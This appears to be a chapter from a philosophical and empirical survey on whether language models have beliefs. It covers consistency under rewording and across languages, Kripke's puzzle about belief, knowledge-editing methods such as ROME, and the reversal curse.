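Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, avoid most of these problems by leaving the question as it is and putting a neutral sentence in front of it. For example, "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" comes before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. GPT-4.1 wrote the sentences, instructed to stay on topic without supporting or contradicting any answer. To check that the sentences were neutral, Wu and colleagues counted 26 models' correct answers to a set of statistics questions with and without them. The differences centred on zero, so the sentences didn't help or mislead the models overall, though individual sentences could still have done either.

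Instead of taking only the most probable reply, Wu and colleagues sampled 30 replies to the plain question and 30 with added sentences. They then compared how the answers were distributed. For short answers, apart from a correction for sample size, their score is

C3 = 1 − ½ × Σ (*p*ₐ − *q*ₐ)²,

where *p*ₐ is the share of replies that give answer *a* to the plain question, *q*ₐ is its share with the added sentences, and the sum runs over all answers. C3 stands for cross-contextual consistency. If a model says 1986 in 80 per cent of its replies and 1984 in the rest, and the added sentences make this an even split, the score is 1 − ½ × (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.91. If it changes completely from one year to the other, the score is 0.

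A model that splits its answers evenly between two years in both conditions gets a perfect 1. The score therefore measures whether context shifts the answers, not whether the model firmly holds any of them. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the average agreement between a reply from one condition and a reply from the other. It would give the evenly split model 0.5. On SimpleQA, the two scores predicted correctness about equally well.

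They compared C3 with three other ways to tell which answers to trust: agreement across rewordings, agreement across repetitions of the same question, and the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the chance that a question the model tends to get right has a higher score than one it tends to get wrong, averaged over 16 models. Random scores would give 0.50.

| Benchmark | Neutral sentence (C3) | Rewording | Repetition | Stated confidence |
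|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| MMLU (high-school statistics) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The models' stated confidence is almost useless here. Surprisingly, agreement across rewordings does worse on every benchmark than repeating the question. Wu and colleagues suspect that rewriting changes the meaning of some questions, which would add disagreement unrelated to the model's knowledge. The neutral sentences do best throughout, though their lead over repetition is small for biographies. They needn't be well chosen, since random snippets of web text used in their place still gave 0.80 on SimpleQA.

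Wu and colleagues also plotted C3 by release date for 26 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. C3 rose over time, and they conclude that newer models "become progressively more credible". But the plot covers only the statistics questions, where C3 is worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. The rise is evidence that extra context has less effect on newer models' answers, and weaker evidence that those answers deserve more trust.

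Neither study covers the frontier models of late 2026. The newest models in Faghih and colleagues' main comparison are GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, and GPT-5 appears only as a judge of rewordings. Wu and colleagues did test GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only on the statistics questions, and with added sentences. We therefore can't infer from the rewording figures how often a current frontier model changes its answer. The trends with model size and release date suggest it would do so less often than the models tested, at least in mathematics.

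### Why a stable answer need not be a belief

Answers that stay the same when a question is reworded are more often correct, but they don't necessarily show what a model believes. A simpler explanation is that when a fact appears often in the training text, and in many phrasings, a model can reproduce it more easily and more consistently when the prompt changes, whether or not the model believes anything.

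A model can also easily give stable answers without understanding the question. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, such as London for every person's place of birth. It was perfectly consistent but right only 23 per cent of the time. In Faghih and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest mismatch rate on SimpleQA, at 1.8 per cent, mainly because it declined to answer 97 per cent of the questions and so rarely said that anything was true.

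Correctness is a poor standard for judging a measure of belief, because people hold false beliefs as firmly as true ones. Someone who is convinced that lead pipes are harmless will say so however the question is worded. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions on which models gave wrong answers that extra context didn't change. If stability is evidence of belief, it is just as good evidence for these answers as for correct ones. But a measure that perfectly predicted correctness would give these answers low scores, and so would fail to detect any beliefs behind them.

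One way to separate consistency from knowledge is to ask questions that a model can't get wrong. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, wrote multiple-choice questions for which every option is correct, and tested whether a model's belief changes as the text it is working from grows longer. Size alone didn't make models more consistent, though further training on code and mathematics did. Faghih and colleagues did find that larger models were steadier, perhaps partly because those models knew more of the answers, but the two tests differ in too many ways to settle this.

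A belief also affects more than someone's answers to one question. Ann's belief, for example, leads her to replace her pipes and keep children away from old paint. Rewording a question tests only whether a model gives the same answer. Smolin and Wilder instead tested whether one degree of belief could account for a range of decisions, which is closer to what we expect of a believer.

Rewording a question is only half of an adequate test of a model's answers. A model that believes that lead is poisonous should give the same answer when the content stays the same and a different one when the content changes. If it says "yes" to every wording of "Is lead poisonous?" and also to "Is lead harmless?", its answers are stable but don't express that belief. Elazar and colleagues cite earlier findings of a similar problem in models of BERT's generation, which tended to produce both facts and their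 negations. Correct answers to many different questions show some sensitivity to content, but a better test would pair every rewording with a question that looks almost the same but should get the opposite answer.

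## Does a belief survive a change of name or language?

The rewording tests mostly kept the names in a question and stayed in English. Changing a name or switching languages is a harder test of whether someone has a single belief, because even with people it can be unclear what they believe after such a change. The best-known examples come from Kripke's *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979).

### Pierre and Paderewski

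When people report what others believe, they rely on two principles that seem too obvious to need stating:

- Disquotation: if a normal speaker of a language sincerely accepts a sentence on reflection, the speaker believes what the sentence says.
- Translation: if a sentence is true, a translation of it into another language is true as well.

"Normal" means that the speaker uses the words with their standard meanings. "Sincerely" excludes liars and actors, and "on reflection" excludes slips. The principle leaves out sentences with indexicals such as "I" and "you".

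Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He has heard of a distant city called Londres, and he says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to a shabby part of London and picks up English from neighbours who know no French. He learns that the city he lives in is called "London", and he says "London is not pretty". He never takes back the French sentence, because he assumes that Londres is a different city.

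The two principles now imply that Pierre has contradictory beliefs. The French version of disquotation implies that *Pierre croit que Londres est jolie*, and so, by translation, that Pierre believes that London is pretty. The English version implies that he believes that London is not pretty.

Kripke finds a problem with each possible verdict. If we discount what Pierre says in French, we must say either that he never believed that London is pretty or that he has stopped believing it. But before he moved, he was like any other French speaker who admired London from afar, and he insists that he hasn't changed his mind. If we discount what he says in English, we treat him differently from neighbours who use the same words and know the same facts. An electric shock that wiped out his French would make him exactly like them, and it would be odd if losing memories gave him a new belief. Discounting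 both sentences combines these problems. If we accept both, Pierre has contradictory beliefs, although he might be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass, and logic can't supply the information he lacks.

Pierre also can't combine the two beliefs in his reasoning. Suppose he had said in French only that if New York is pretty, so is London. Together with his English belief that London isn't pretty, this implies that New York isn't pretty either. Pierre can't draw that conclusion, however good a logician he is, and doing so would be a fallacy by his own standards.

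Kripke's second case needs no translation. Peter hears of a famous pianist named Paderewski and agrees that "Paderewski had musical talent". From other people, he hears of a Polish prime minister named Paderewski. He doubts that politicians are musical, supposes that two men had the same name, and says "Paderewski had no musical talent". There was only one Paderewski, so disquotation alone implies that Peter believes both that the man had musical talent and that he had none.

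### Replies to the puzzle

A Fregean would say that Pierre thinks of London in two ways, as the enchanting city he heard of and as the ugly one he lives in. Kripke replies that the puzzle doesn't depend on this difference. Pierre could have learned in both languages that the city is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace. He could still think that "London" and "Londres" name different cities, as long as he also thought that "England" and "Angleterre" name different countries and that "Buckingham Palace" and "le Palais de Buckingham" name different palaces. This is a strong objection to the view that a mode of presentation is a list of descriptions. It has less force against Crimmins and Perry, who explained belief reports in terms of a thinker's private notions of things, because Pierre can have two notions of London even if he associates the same facts with each.

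Another possible solution is to stop translating names. English speakers could then say only that Pierre believes that *Londres* is pretty, which Kripke calls a "word salad" of two languages. The ban would also have to cover words for natural kinds, since someone who had learned "lapin" in France and "rabbit" in England might wonder whether the words named two similar species. And it wouldn't solve the Paderewski case, where the name stays the same.

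Russellians can say of Pierre, as they did of O'Leary, that he believes a proposition and its negation in different ways. Lewis (1981) argues in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* that the puzzle refutes a simple analysis of belief sentences. He thinks the analysis also fails because it implies that believers have a knowledge of essences that they lack. Bach used the Paderewski case in a 1997 paper to argue that a that-clause doesn't have to specify what someone believes. On his view, "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" can be true without specifying which of Peter's two conceptions of the man it concerns.

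One can also reject disquotation as a general rule and attribute beliefs on the basis of everything a person says and does. This fits Pierre well, because all his behaviour makes sense once we know he thinks there are two cities. But it doesn't tell us whether he believes that London is pretty. Kripke anticipated such replies. He granted that the facts about Pierre can be described completely in other terms, but said that avoiding the question doesn't solve the puzzle.

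The puzzle also weakens the case for fine-grained content. O'Leary seemed to contradict himself only if we could swap "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" in reports of his beliefs, so many philosophers blamed the swap. Pierre's case produces the same kind of contradiction from ordinary translation. Kripke even gives an argument for swapping names. Hebrew has two names for Germany, roughly "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah". Both become "Germany" in English, so we can translate a Hebrew sentence containing one name into English and then back into Hebrew with the other. If translation preserves truth, swapping the names does too. Kripke thought it would be foolish to draw any conclusion about swapping names from such cases until we understand them better.

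### How a language model differs from Pierre

Suppose a chatbot answers "Yes" to "Is lead poisonous?" and "Nein" to "Ist Blei giftig?" If both principles apply to it, it believes that lead is poisonous and that lead is not poisonous. As with Pierre, each answer would be good evidence of a belief if we had heard the chatbot speak only that language.

But Pierre doesn't know that London is Londres, because he learned English without translating it and nobody told him. A chatbot will usually say, if asked, that "Blei" is German for lead, and it can also translate the question. It has the information that Pierre would need to notice his mistake, so if it has contradictory beliefs, ignorance of the translation doesn't explain them.

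The chatbot's answers may also not meet the conditions for disquotation. A one-word reply without any reasoning is hardly assent "on reflection". One could show the chatbot both answers and ask whether they are compatible. Pierre would say that they are, because they concern different cities. If the chatbot withdraws one, the withdrawn answer was more like a slip than one of Pierre's beliefs. A small model that understands Arabic poorly isn't a normal speaker of Arabic, so its Arabic answers may not show what it believes.

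Another difference is that Pierre is certainly one person, whereas two conversations with a chatbot may involve two believers who merely disagree. Pierre's failure to reason about New York suggests a test that avoids this problem. An experimenter could give a model one premise in French and another in English within a single conversation, and check whether it draws the conclusion. Success would show that the model can connect the two sentences, but it could do this by translating the premises without believing either.

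### Names, descriptions and other people's beliefs

Pierre's case concerns what a believer says about the world. Models also have to interpret reports of other people's beliefs. These reports contain opaque contexts, so ordinary speakers would say that Lois believes that Superman is strong but would not say that she believes that Clark Kent is strong.

According to Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, such contexts make a language harder to learn from text. They call a language strongly transparent if every expression in it means the same wherever it appears. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a learner can work out which expressions of such a language are equivalent if it can find out whether any two of them mean the same in a given context. Wu and colleagues prove that a compositional language with opaque contexts can't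 be strongly transparent. A language is compositional in their sense if the meaning of a whole sentence is a function *f* of the meanings of its parts. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be two names with the same meaning, and let *l* and *r* be the words to their left and right. If every part keeps its meaning in every sentence, then

⟦*l e*₁ *r*⟧ = *f*(⟦*l*⟧, ⟦*e*₁⟧, ⟦*r*⟧) = *f*(⟦*l*⟧, ⟦*e*₂⟧, ⟦*r*⟧) = ⟦*l e*₂ *r*⟧.

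The two sentences therefore mean the same. But in an opaque context they don't, so in a language with opaque contexts some part of a sentence must change its meaning.

The proof is sound, but it applies to English only if English has opaque contexts in this sense. Frege would say that it does, but Russellians would disagree, since they hold that the two reports about Lois have the same truth value.

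To test how much transparency matters, Wu and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language of logical formulas. Each training example joined two formulas with the same truth value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). A probe on the activations of a GPT-2-style model then classified new pairs of formulas as equivalent or not with 98.8 per cent accuracy. In a second, non-transparent version of the language, a negation could reverse the meaning of "T" or "F" elsewhere in the formula, and the probe's accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent.

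For English, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, which are several years older than ChatGPT. They paired names with descriptions, such as "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space", and kept only pairs that the model associated when prompted. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" counted as non-equivalent, because she might not know that Gagarin went to space. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" counted as equivalent. A probe sorted such pairs perfectly, but it could have done so from verbs like "wants" alone. The researchers therefore joined the two kinds of clause with "and", so that every sentence contained both kinds of verb, and changed the wording in only one clause. Accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2-XL and 51.0 per cent for BERT-large, where chance was 50. With GPT-2-XL, the probe labelled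 most pairs equivalent, so it correctly classified 85 per cent of the equivalent pairs and 16 per cent of the others.

Using descriptions avoids part of the philosophical dispute, since even Russellians accept that swapping a name for a description can change what someone wants or believes. But the two sentences about Lao are equivalent only in that they have the same truth value in the actual world. On the possible-worlds theory they express different propositions, because Laos could have chosen another official language. The test therefore shows whether a model's activations reflect when a swap preserves truth value, not whether they reflect when two sentences express the same proposition. A probe's failure on two old models is also weak evidence of what current models would reply.

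A more direct test would tell a model that Lois has never discovered Clark Kent's secret, and then ask whether Lois believes that Superman is strong, whether she believes that Clark Kent is strong, and whether Clark Kent is in fact strong. Most people would answer yes, no and yes. A model that answers yes to all three has probably credited Lois with its own knowledge, though a Russellian would call its second answer literally true. A model that answers yes, no and no has failed to infer that Clark Kent is strong from the fact that he is Superman, which is a mistake on any theory. Even the expected answers would show only that the model can report someone else's limited point of view, not whether its own beliefs are sensitive to names.

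### The same question in several languages

In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, an early cross-language study inspired by Frege's distinction between sense and reference, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) asked GPT-3.5 questions in English. They also had the model translate the questions into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, or paraphrase them in English, then asked it the new versions and counted how often the two answers agreed. Because the model wrote the translations itself, it had in effect already treated each question and its translation as equivalent, unlike Pierre.

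GPT-3.5 often gave a different answer when Ohmer and colleagues reworded or translated a question. When they asked who had won medals in Olympic downhill skiing, it gave the same answer to a question and its English paraphrase 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent when they repeated the question unchanged. On a task where the model had to say whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another, translating everything into German reduced agreement with the English answers to 51.2 per cent.

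Most of that disagreement came from translating the instruction rather than the sentences the model was judging. Agreement was 88.5 per cent when Ohmer and colleagues translated only those sentences and left the instruction in English, but 57.9 per cent when they translated only the instruction. GPT-3.5 seems to have interpreted the German instruction differently on this task, so the disagreement is weak evidence that its beliefs about what follows from what had changed. In a test of reading comprehension the pattern was reversed, with 84.7 per cent agreement when only the passage and question were in German and 94.1 per cent when only the instruction was.

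*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) has a far larger dataset, with 58,807 facts from Wikidata, each written as a four-option multiple-choice question in twelve languages, including Bengali, Japanese and Swahili. The researchers tested two models with about seven billion parameters each on 2,039 of the facts. OLMo-2, whose training text was mostly English, answered only 1.7 per cent of them correctly in all twelve languages. Qwen-2.5, which had more multilingual training, scored 5.3 per cent.

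These figures are low partly because a model has to get every version of a question right, as with rewordings. OLMo-2 was right about 47 per cent of the time in the nine languages with the most training text and 38 per cent in the other three. If its answers in different languages had been unrelated, it would have got about 0.006 per cent of the facts right in all twelve. The actual figure is nearly 300 times higher, so the answers are related, though perhaps only because some facts are easy in every language.

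In *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged whether 1,500 claims were true or false in eight languages. According to the appendix, all of the claims come from BMLAMA-53, an existing multilingual test of factual knowledge, although Ahmad and colleagues also describe them as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. They made the false claims by replacing the right answer with a wrong one. They used half of the claims for fitting and tested the models on the rest.

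The table gives each model's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random true claim above a random false one. A model that only guessed would score 0.5. Of the claims that a model judged correctly in English, the last column shows how many it got wrong in each of the seven other languages, on average.

| Model | AUROC in English | AUROC in other languages | Lost in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
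| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 28.5% |
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 25.0% |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 16.1% |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.861 | 11.8% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 11.7% |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 10.5% |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 9.7% |

On average, models also judged correctly in other languages 84.3 per cent of the claims they had judged correctly in English. If a model's verdicts in two languages were unrelated, this share would equal the models' accuracy outside English, which averaged 72.7 per cent. The agreement is therefore greater than chance would produce, but the two smallest models failed to judge correctly in translation at least a quarter of the claims they got right in English.

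Counting right and wrong answers can miss changes in how often a model gives each answer. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, sampled each of four models repeatedly in six languages and compared these frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance is 0 if two distributions are the same and 1, on its usual scale, if they have nothing in common. The average ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. For comparison, a model that gives one of two answers 70 per cent of the time in one language and 40 per cent in another has a distance of about 0.26. Some of the measured distance must be due to chance, because there were so few samples per question.

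The answers shifted most for people's occupations (0.41) and cities of origin (0.40), and least for capitals (0.13). Someone can have two occupations or two nationalities, so a model that names one in German and the other in English may be right both times.

### Missing, unexpressed or stored twice?

A model that answers correctly in English and wrongly in Arabic may not have the knowledge available when it reads Arabic. Alternatively, the knowledge may be present as it processes the Arabic question but not affect its answer. Or the model may have stored two separate contents, one learned from English text and the other from Arabic text. In that case it would be most like Pierre, since each content would guide its answers in only one language.

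Some of the gap seems to come from missing knowledge. Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 when various writers were born and where various companies had their headquarters. The model usually did comparatively better when the language of the question matched the country. For example, it did nearly four percentage points better than average in Dutch on questions about Dutch writers. This advantage would be hard to explain if the model had one store of facts that it could use equally well in any language. It could come from separate stores, or from a common store that the model can use more easily in some languages than in others.

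One way to find out whether a model has a fact at all is to let it change languages before it answers. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) did this with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One set of questions was about things that had a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested, and the other was about facts that Wikipedia covers in all of them. Compared with answering directly, reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 and 7 percentage points on the two sets. The gains were 15 and 16 points when the models first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language to reason in, which took about the same amount of computation. Always reasoning in English raised accuracy by 9 and 12 points.

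Since Diskind and colleagues changed no weights and gave the models no outside information, the models must have had many of the facts they failed to state at first. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model has a single content that is hard to reach or stores the content only under another language. A bilingual person who remembers a childhood street only in her first language would show the same pattern.

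Ahmad and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3B's activations for Arabic claims. The probe had an AUROC of 0.871, while the model's own verdicts on the same claims scored 0.523, barely above chance. The activations therefore contained information about which claims were true, but the model's verdicts reflected almost none of this information.

Comparing probes and verdicts in all eight models allowed Ahmad and colleagues to divide the gap between English and the other languages:

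| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 |
| Model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| Lost between probe and verdict | 0.066 | 0.086 |

The probes do worse outside English, by 0.026 before rounding, which suggests that the models encode somewhat less about the truth of these claims. The drop from the probes' score to the models' answers is also 0.021 larger than in English. On this measure, a little over half of the gap is missing knowledge and a little under half is knowledge that the models don't express. A better probe might find information that these missed, which would change the split.

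To recover the unexpressed part, Ahmad and colleagues shifted and rotated each language's activations to line up with the English ones. In their toy example, a model's verdict depends only on the first of two coordinates. True claims in Arabic sit at (4, 7) and (6, 7), and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The first coordinate is 4 or 6 in either case, so the verdict can't separate them. Subtracting the average position, (5, 5), and rotating by 90 degrees clockwise moves the true claims to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the false ones to (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The first coordinate now separates them, although the correction added no information about which claims are true.

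Applying this correction at up to three layers raised Llama-3B's score in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841. Averaged over all the models, the share of claims lost in translation fell from 15.7 to 12.3 per cent. When Ahmad and colleagues paired claims in Arabic and other languages with the wrong English claims before computing the rotation, the models did much worse than with no correction. The improvement therefore depends on pairing the claims correctly.

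This is good evidence of unexpressed knowledge, but the model could still store the same fact twice, since two separate copies can match perfectly after one is rotated. To show that it stores the fact only once, researchers would have to change the fact in one language and check whether it also changes in the other.

Manev's other experiments suggest that some differences between languages arise because the prompt's language affects which answer the model chooses. When Gemma 3 was told in English to answer from the perspective of someone from the target culture, its answers moved toward those it gave in German, Spanish or Bulgarian in eight of nine comparisons. The model could evidently give those answers in English too. This fits a store shared across languages better than separate stores for each language, although a persona may also bring in stereotypes that happen to match the other language's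 answers.

The best evidence for separate learning in each language comes from further training. When von Rad and colleagues trained OLMo-2 on correct answers in all twelve languages, its accuracy on new questions rose by about four points, but the share it got right in every language barely changed. They interpret this as the model memorising the format separately in each language. The same training made the more multilingual Qwen-2.5 more consistent, raising the share of facts it got right in all languages from 5.3 to 8.7 per cent. How far a model keeps its languages separate thus seems to depend on how it was trained.

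### Agreement on a wrong answer

Correct answers in two languages are weak evidence of a single belief, because a model could have learned each one separately from accurate texts. Ohmer and colleagues point out that a shared mistake is stronger evidence. The capital of Morocco is Rabat. If GPT-3.5 answers Marrakesh in English and Marrakesch in German, it is less likely to have learned the two answers separately, because the English and German texts would both have to contain the same error.

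Ohmer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave the same answer across languages less often when its English answer was wrong than when it was right. Its wrong answers also varied more when the researchers repeated the same question in English, but this explained only part of the difference. They conclude that the model had learned many of its correct answers separately in each language. If so, its high agreement on easy questions overstates how much knowledge it shares across languages.

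OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 were consistently wrong across twelve languages on 1.5 and 1.7 per cent of the PolyFact questions, respectively. If their mistakes in different languages had been unrelated, they would have been wrong in all twelve on less than 0.1 per cent. But the mistakes could be related without reflecting a false belief, because a fact that few texts mention is hard in every language, and a model that doesn't know a country's capital may guess its most famous city each time. A shared mistake is most informative when it is specific and hard to guess, such as the same wrong year of birth for a minor writer.

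How the agreement came about also matters. DCO, one of the training methods that von Rad and colleagues compared, trains a model to give matching probabilities to the answers in different languages. It raised the share of facts that OLMo-2 got right in every language from 1.7 to 6.4 per cent, but it also raised the share it got consistently wrong from 1.5 to 4.1 per cent. A developer can therefore make a model's answers agree across languages without making them correct. If a model has been trained this way, even a specific mistake that it repeats across languages may show only that it has learned to match its answers.

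## If a model learns a fact in one wording, does it hold it in others?

Matching answers across two wordings of a fact are weak evidence of a single belief, because a model may have learned each wording separately, just as it may have learned the fact separately in two languages. A more informative test is to change one answer and see whether the other changes too. Suppose researchers alter a model so that it answers "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. If it also answers "Rome" when asked where tourists go to climb the tower, the two answers probably depend on a common state. If it still answers "Paris", they depend at least partly on different states.

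This inference needs two checks. First, the change must not affect unrelated answers, because a model that now answers "Rome" for every landmark has only learned to say "Rome". Second, the researchers must not have taught the model the second wording as well, because then they would have made two changes.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Researchers can change a single fact in a model by rewriting some of its weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known method for this called ROME, short for rank-one model editing.

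Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model retrieves facts. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" a less likely answer. Then they restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring them just before the answer made "Seattle" more likely again, as expected. Restoring them in the middle layers at the last token of the name also did this, which suggests that the model retrieves facts about a thing as soon as it has processed the thing's name.

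The method treats part of one middle layer as a lookup table. A matrix of weights *W* takes a list of numbers *k* (the key), which represents the subject, and returns a list *v* (the value), which carries information about it, so that *Wk* = *v*. Moving the Eiffel Tower takes three steps:

1. Find the key. Run about 50 short texts that end in "The Eiffel Tower" through the model, and average the numbers that enter the matrix at the last token. Call the result *k*\*.
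2. Find the new value. Search for a list *v*\* that would make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome" if the layer returned it. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that it remains a tower.
3. Rewrite the matrix so that the old key returns the new value:

Ŵ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

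The matrix *C* is computed from the keys of ordinary Wikipedia text and reduces unwanted changes to other entries. Multiplying Ŵ by *k*\* gives *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output changes by Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*. In the simplest case, where *C* is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, a key whose overlap with *k*\* is 0.9 receives 90 per cent of the change, and a key with no overlap receives none. The edit therefore affects anything with a similar key, even if it is a different thing.

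Meng and colleagues tried several methods on 7,500 false facts. The table gives three results for GPT-2 XL, as percentages. The first two columns show how often the new answer was more probable than the old one. The last column shows how often the correct answer remained more probable for similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris.

| Method | Edited wording | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
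|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Training one layer on the new fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Training with a limit almost always worked in the edited wording but in fewer than half of the others, so it came closest to changing only a verbal habit. Training without a limit changed answers in more of the other wordings, but also changed answers about the wrong subjects. ROME's edits carried over to other wordings and left most similar subjects alone, which is good evidence that different wordings draw on a common state. But the change was weaker in the other wordings, where the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 62.7 percentage points on average, compared with 97.9 in the edited wording.

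### Where the edit stops

ROME changes what the model retrieves at the word "Tower", before it has processed the rest of the sentence, so the edit affects most questions containing the name. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the edited model put the tower near St Peter's Basilica if the prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower. But when the name was left out, a prompt about Rome led the model to talk about the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower.

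The Colosseum answer is weak evidence of failure, because someone who believed that the tower was in Rome might still think of the Colosseum first. The answer about Paris is stronger evidence. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in only one direction. In their example, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

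The same post reports an edit that gave cheese an absurd origin. The edit sometimes affected "cheddar" and other cheeses but had no effect on the French word "fromage". Another edit made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The model said "English" when the prompt contained her name but "French" when the prompt described her by one of her films. This looks like a failure to connect a name with a description, though the model may have guessed the language from the film. Edits can also spread where they shouldn't. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, a model continued "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome", which looks much more like a verbal habit than a belief about where the museum is.

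Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, found some evidence that such edits change more than a word. They edited Gemma-2-2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and compared the model's features before and after. Features are patterns of internal activity that researchers can often match to a topic. Some of the features that appeared or disappeared in the edits they examined were for the history and geography of the old and new places. However, a model that is about to write "Rome" may activate associations with Rome whatever it believes about the tower. The tool they used to find the features also described the model less accurately after the edit.

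### Other names and further consequences

The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether an edit to one fact in a model carries over to other names for the subject and to related facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The aliasing test uses questions about Prince's siblings that call him by his full name, Prince Rogers Nelson. Other tests cover whether Prince is now Carminowe's brother, what Prince's siblings do for a living, and who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are.

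In every setting, accuracy on the aliasing test was at least 86.8 per cent. The edited models often failed the tests of other consequences. When ROME was used to edit GPT-J, accuracy on simple logical consequences was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. This excludes many cases where the model hadn't learned the alias, but not cases where it had learned the old fact separately under each name.

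Newer editing methods show the same contrast. In a test of 100 edits about popular subjects, *SUIT* (2025) reports perfect aliasing scores for two of these methods, SUIT and AlphaEdit. But both scored zero on questions like the one about Paisley Park Records, where the model has to identify the subject from a description. This may be because the model identifies the founder only after the edited layer has done its lookup.

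MEMIT, a successor to ROME, scored 13.1 per cent on aliasing in the same test, far below the figures that Cohen and colleagues reported. But such benchmark scores cover only edits that worked. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 out of 100 edits qualified, depending on the condition. Differences between methods may therefore partly reflect which edits were counted.

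### The reversal curse

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts, is closer than weight editing to the way models normally learn. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used it to teach GPT-3 invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the description before the name. When the researchers gave the largest model a description in a wording it hadn't seen, it produced the right name 96.7 per cent of the time. When they gave it the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1 per cent of the time.

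They taught the model other facts with the name first. When given the description, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one from the training set. So what it had learned carried over to new wordings but not to a new order, even though anyone who understands both versions of a sentence can see that they have the same truth value.

GPT-4 showed a milder version of this with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This result is less conclusive, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained, and its training may have made it less likely to identify private individuals.

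Researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, reversing the word order but keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data and raised a small model's success on reversed questions from nearly zero to 50 per cent. According to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), the failure comes from the order in which models process text, not from an inability to understand inverse relations such as "husband of" and "wife of".

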